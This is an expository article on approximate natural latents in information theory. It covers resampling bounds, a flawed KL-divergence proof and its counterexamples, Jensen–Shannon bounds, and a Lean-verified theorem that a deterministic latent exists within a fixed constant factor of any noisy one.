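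With two observables, a noisy latent Λ has one mediation error, I(X₁;X₂|Λ), and two leave-one-out redundancy errors, I(Λ;X₂|X₁) for X₁ and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) for X₂. A deterministic latent must meet the stricter standard of single-observable redundancy, whose errors are H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂). The two redundancy standards agree if Λ is a function of X₁ and X₂ together, because knowing both then leaves no uncertainty about Λ.

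*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* calls a variable approximately determined if its conditional entropy given the observable is close to zero. Some function of the observable then equals the variable with high probability, though the post leaves this question open. The function that guesses the variable's most likely value given the observable is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits.

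### Resampling

To resample a latent, we discard its value and draw a new one from its conditional distribution. Drawing the new value given both observables, as with the coin's bias, leaves all three errors unchanged. If we draw it given X₁ alone, the new latent Λ′ depends on X₂ only through X₁, so the redundancy error for X₁ is zero, but the other two errors can change.

Let Λ be a fair coin toss, and let X₁ and X₂ be reports on it, each right 90% of the time with independent mistakes.

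1. Before resampling, the mediation error is 0 and each redundancy error is 0.211 bits.
2. Given X₁, the toss matches the report with probability 0.9. We therefore let Λ′ equal X₁ with probability 0.9 and the opposite otherwise.
3. Three independent 10% errors now separate Λ′ from X₂, so the two differ 24.4% of the time.
4. The redundancy error for X₁ is now 0, the one for X₂ is 0.333 bits, and the mediation error is 0.122 bits.

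The sum of the errors rises from 0.422 to 0.454 bits. This increase is small, but a general method needs a limit that holds for every distribution.

### The question of a deterministic replacement

A deterministic replacement always exists when all three errors are exactly zero. The possible pairs of values of X₁ and X₂ then fall into blocks. Each value of either observable belongs to only one block, and the observables are independent within a block. The block label is therefore a function of either observable alone, and it is a natural latent. For two letters that share only their date, the block label is the date.

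In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the approximate version. They wanted a proof that if some latent has all three errors at most ε, then there is a latent whose mediation error, H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are all at most Cε. They suggested 2 or 3 as good values for C.

The same C must work for every distribution. For any single distribution with a positive minimum error, the claim is almost trivial. If the best noisy latent has an error of 0.01 bits and some deterministic latent has an error of 1 bit, C = 100 works for that distribution. But other distributions might need 10,000 or more. The intersection rule failed this way, because the ratio was finite for each distribution but had no upper bound across all of them.

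A bound that ignores ε is easy to find. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, describes joint work with Jeremy Gillen on two simple candidates. A copy of X₁ mediates perfectly, and its only error is H(X₁|X₂). A constant latent has no redundancy errors, and its mediation error is I(X₁;X₂). Some deterministic latent therefore always has a total error of at most

min[I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂), H(X₂|X₁)].

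For two reports on a coin toss, the sums of the three errors, in bits, are:

| Chance that a report is wrong | The toss itself | Resampled from X₁ | Copy of X₁ | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.119 | 0.162 | 0.140 | 0.860 |
| 5.8% | 0.358 | 0.426 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.422 | 0.454 | 0.680 | 0.320 |

No other function of two binary reports beats both the copy and the constant function. At an error rate of 5.8%, the best deterministic latent therefore has 1.4 times the summed error of the toss, so no fixed constant below 1.4 can hold for that measure. In the numerical searches that Harwood describes, the best deterministic latent never had more than about twice the error of the best noisy one.

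Harwood and Gillen considered proving that a noisy latent's error is always at least a fixed fraction of the minimum above, but this fails for some distributions. For the letters with a shared date, the date is an exact natural latent with zero error, yet all three quantities in the minimum are positive if the texts vary. Anyone proving a general bound therefore has to consider intermediate latents, such as the date, as well as copies and constants.

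### The factor of 9

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell claimed in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that resampling from one observable multiplies the redundancy error by at most 9. If both redundancy errors were at most ε, the resampled latent would have one error of zero and the other at most 9ε. The claim assumed that every combination of observable values has positive probability, but it put no limit on the number of values. The proof had three steps:

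1. Replace Λ with a latent that shows Λ with a small probability and is otherwise blank. This shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so it seems enough to study tiny errors.
2. For tiny errors, replace the KL divergence with twice the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√P − √Q)². This is an ordinary Euclidean distance between the square roots of the probabilities.
3. Connect the resampled distribution to its factorized version by three steps, each about √ε long. The total distance is at most 3√ε, and squaring it gives 9ε.

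*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, published on 22 August, used this claim to answer the bounty question, again with a factor of 9. The proof resampled the latent to make one redundancy error zero, then used a latent whose three errors could not all be reduced. Merging any of its values that can occur with the same value of one observable made the latent a deterministic function of that observable.

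Harwood and Gillen worked through the argument for about 20 hours before finding a fatal flaw, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. The approximation in step 2 requires the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to 1, but step 1 makes both probabilities small without changing their ratio. If an outcome has probability z under P and a millionth of that under Q, the KL divergence is about 6.4 times the value that step 2 gives, however small z is.

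Harwood and Gillen's first counterexample had a resampled error more than 10 times the larger of the two original redundancy errors. They used exact symbolic calculations because nearly all the probability lay on one outcome, and rounding errors could have caused the result. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar numerical counterexamples before but had attributed them to rounding errors. Harwood and Gillen then found a family of counterexamples in which the ratio grows without limit, so no larger constant in place of 9 would make the theorem true. Wentworth and Lorell had also relied on the proof in a post of 4 September, and they later added a note there saying that the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open.

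### How a rare event breaks the KL bound

A simpler example shows the same growth. Let X₁ record whether a rare fault occurs, with probability ε. Let X₂ record whether an alarm rings, which happens in half of all faults and never otherwise. Let Λ be a copy of X₂. Mediation and the redundancy condition for X₂ then hold exactly. Only the redundancy condition for X₁ has an error, which is ε bits because a fault leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the alarm rings.

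Now resample Λ from X₁. If there is no fault, Λ′ is 0. If there is a fault, Λ′ is a fresh coin toss. With probability ε/4, there is a fault, the alarm stays silent, and Λ′ is 1. Someone who knows only that the alarm is silent gives Λ′ = 1 a probability of about ε/4, but learning of the fault raises this to 1/2. The KL divergence weighs this outcome by the logarithm of the ratio, log(2/ε), so the redundancy error for X₂ becomes

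I(Λ′;X₁|X₂) ≈ ε · (¼·log(1/ε) + 0.36).

The mediation error rises to the same value. For ε = 10⁻¹², each of these errors is 10.3 times the original, and the ratio keeps growing as ε falls, even though every variable is binary.

Resampling from X₂ would leave this latent unchanged. But if we add an independent second system in which X₁ and X₂ swap roles, resampling from either observable fails. Giving the impossible combinations tiny positive probabilities barely changes the errors, so the post's assumption about positive probabilities doesn't help.

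The example shows only that resampling can make a good latent much worse. It does not rule out a good deterministic latent, since Λ is itself a function of X₂ and has a total error of ε.

One weaker statement about KL divergence does survive. Let P be the joint distribution of the observables and Λ. Let Q be the distribution after we resample Λ from X₁, and let S be the distribution after we resample Λ from X₂. If we resample from X₁ and then resample the result from X₂, we get a fourth distribution, R. In the discussion of their post, Wentworth and Lorell prove that

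D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

The proof splits D(P‖R) into D(P‖S) + D(S‖R). Averaging P and Q over X₁ in the same way gives S and R. Averaging cannot increase a KL divergence, so D(S‖R) is at most D(P‖Q). The constant is 1 for alphabets of any size.

This inequality bounds D(P‖R), where P is the original distribution, but the resampled latent's redundancy error is D(Q‖R). In the alarm example, a fault with a silent alarm and Λ′ = 1 has probability zero under P, so it contributes nothing to D(P‖R). Under Q it has probability ε/4 and accounts for most of the growth. KL divergence averages over its first distribution, so a bound on D(P‖R) can miss outcomes that only resampling makes possible.

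### Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. If M = (U + V)/2, then

JS(U,V) = ½·D(U‖M) + ½·D(V‖M).

Suppose we toss a fair coin and draw a value from U if heads and from V if tails. JS(U,V) is the information the value gives about the toss, so it is never more than 1 bit. An outcome can be at most twice as likely under U as under M, so rare events can't produce the large logarithms that made the KL bound fail. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is also a true distance, so it is symmetric, and going through a third distribution never makes the total shorter.

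In the alarm example, let the "error ratio" be the redundancy error for X₂ after resampling, divided by the one for X₁ before it:

| Probability of a fault, ε | Error ratio with KL | Error ratio with Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 | 0.90 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10.3 | 0.90 |
| 10⁻⁹⁰ | 75 | 0.90 |

In October 2025, Lorell proved a bound of this kind for every distribution. Let ε₁, ε₂ and ε_med be the original latent's redundancy errors for X₁ and X₂ and its mediation error, all measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence from the corresponding factorization. After resampling from X₁, the errors are:

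- Redundancy for X₁: 0.
- Redundancy for X₂: at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)².
- Mediation: at most (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)².

If all three original errors are at most ε, these bounds are at most 9ε. The KL proof had failed to establish this constant. Lorell also gives a simpler bound of 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med) on each error.

The proof uses the same distributions P, Q, S and R. The redundancy error for X₂ is now JS(Q,R), and the triangle inequality gives √JS(Q,R) ≤ √JS(Q,S) + √JS(S,R). The first term is at most √ε₁ + √ε₂, by the triangle inequality through P. The second is at most √ε₁, because averaging over X₁ cannot increase the divergence. So √JS(Q,R) is at most 2√ε₁ + √ε₂. The argument for mediation is similar.

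The constants don't depend on alphabet size. The theorem concerns two observables, but each can be a group of any number of variables. The resampled latent is still random, so this theorem alone doesn't answer the bounty question. The bound is also uninformative above 1 bit, because Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 1 bit. In the simpler version, the bound reaches 1 bit when the original errors sum to 0.2 bits.

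### Converting back to KL divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence JS(U,V) is at most half the KL divergence D(U‖V). If every original error is at most ε in KL divergence, each resampled error is at most 4.5ε in Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Going back is harder. A small Jensen–Shannon divergence is compatible with an infinite KL divergence, because U may allow a very rare outcome that is impossible under V. If no outcome is more than K times as likely under U as under V, comparing the two formulas term by term gives

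D(U‖V) ≤ (4 + 2·log K) · JS(U,V).

For the redundancy condition on X₂, K is at most 1/p, where p is the smallest positive probability of any value of X₁ given a value of X₂. If X₁ consists of n binary variables and every combination is possible, p is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so this conversion factor is at least 4 + 2n, or 204 for 100 variables. Lorell's constant does not depend on n, but the KL bound we can derive from it does.

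Rare events also make this factor large, even for small alphabets. In the alarm example, X₁ has only two values, but with ε = 10⁻¹² the KL error after resampling is about 37 times the Jensen–Shannon error.

Jensen–Shannon divergence also lacks the chain rule that splits a KL error into one term per variable. With k independent copies of a system, every KL error is k times as large, but no Jensen–Shannon error can exceed 1 bit. A bound on summed KL errors therefore does not carry over to Jensen–Shannon divergence by simple substitution.

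### A fixed constant for KL errors

In August 2026, Lorell announced a proof that answers the bounty question without Jensen–Shannon divergence. For any two observables with finitely many values, some function of the observables satisfies

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂)]

for every latent Λ, where Γ is the function and C = 1,771. The constant is the same for every distribution and every alphabet size. Because each observable can stand for a group of variables, it also doesn't depend on how many variables are in the two groups.

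Lorell wrote the proof with help from language models, using Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended one, but another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean and confirmed that the proof also covers that version. Lorell published no readable version of the proof and did not explain where 1,771 comes from.

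Other contributors soon reported smaller constants, first 698 and later 96. Another contributor reported a lower bound of 1.948, which is above the value of about 1.838 that Lorell's numerical tests had suggested. If these reports are right, the smallest constant that works for every distribution is between 1.948 and 96.

If each of the three errors of Λ is at most 0.0001 bits, a constant of 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 0.029 bits. A constant of 2 would lower that bound to 0.0006 bits.

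The theorem bounds the sum of the errors, so the new latent may mediate slightly worse than the old one. If it had to mediate at least as well, no fixed constant would be possible. Let X₁ be a fair bit, and let X₂ be a copy that is wrong 18% of the time, as with the two reports that were each right 90% of the time. Let Λ equal X₁ with probability 0.01 and be blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 0.317 bits, and its redundancy errors sum to 0.0068 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.320 bits, so the requirement would rule it out. Every non-constant function of the observables has redundancy errors of at least 0.680 bits, 100 times those of Λ. Lowering the probability that Λ equals X₁ makes this ratio arbitrarily large.

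This example causes no problem when we add up all three errors. The total for Λ is a weighted average of the total for a copy of X₁ and the total for a constant, so at least one of these deterministic latents has a total no larger than Λ's.

### Three or more observables

With at least three observables, we can also use resampling to build a latent without starting from an existing one. We draw a new value for each observable from its distribution given all the others and take the list of new values as the latent. If three letters share only a date, this gives three new letters with the same date and new texts. The date is the only information the new letters contain about the old ones.

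For three observables, Wentworth and Lorell derive an upper bound of 9ε_med + 7ε_red on this latent's single-observable redundancy errors, where ε_med and ε_red are the mediation and redundancy errors of any other latent. Redundancy means that each observable gives nearly as much information about the latent as all of them together. The errors are KL divergences, and the constants do not depend on alphabet size.

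A test of the construction used 24 noisy measurements of one normally distributed quantity. For one randomly chosen measurement, the redundancy error was 2.139 bits for the quantity itself and 2.131 bits for the resampled latent. The resampled latent had a mediation error of 0.001 bits, compared with zero for the original quantity.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* argues that the construction also works when two agents disagree slightly about rare events, which can otherwise lead them to very different latents. But the resampled latent is still random, so the construction doesn't give a deterministic replacement.

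Soon after Lorell's announcement, a contributor reported an extension of the Lean proof for a deterministic latent over any number of observables. The extension covers single-observable redundancy, leave-one-out redundancy and the conditions between them, but its constant depends on the number of observables. Whether any proof could avoid this dependence is an open question.
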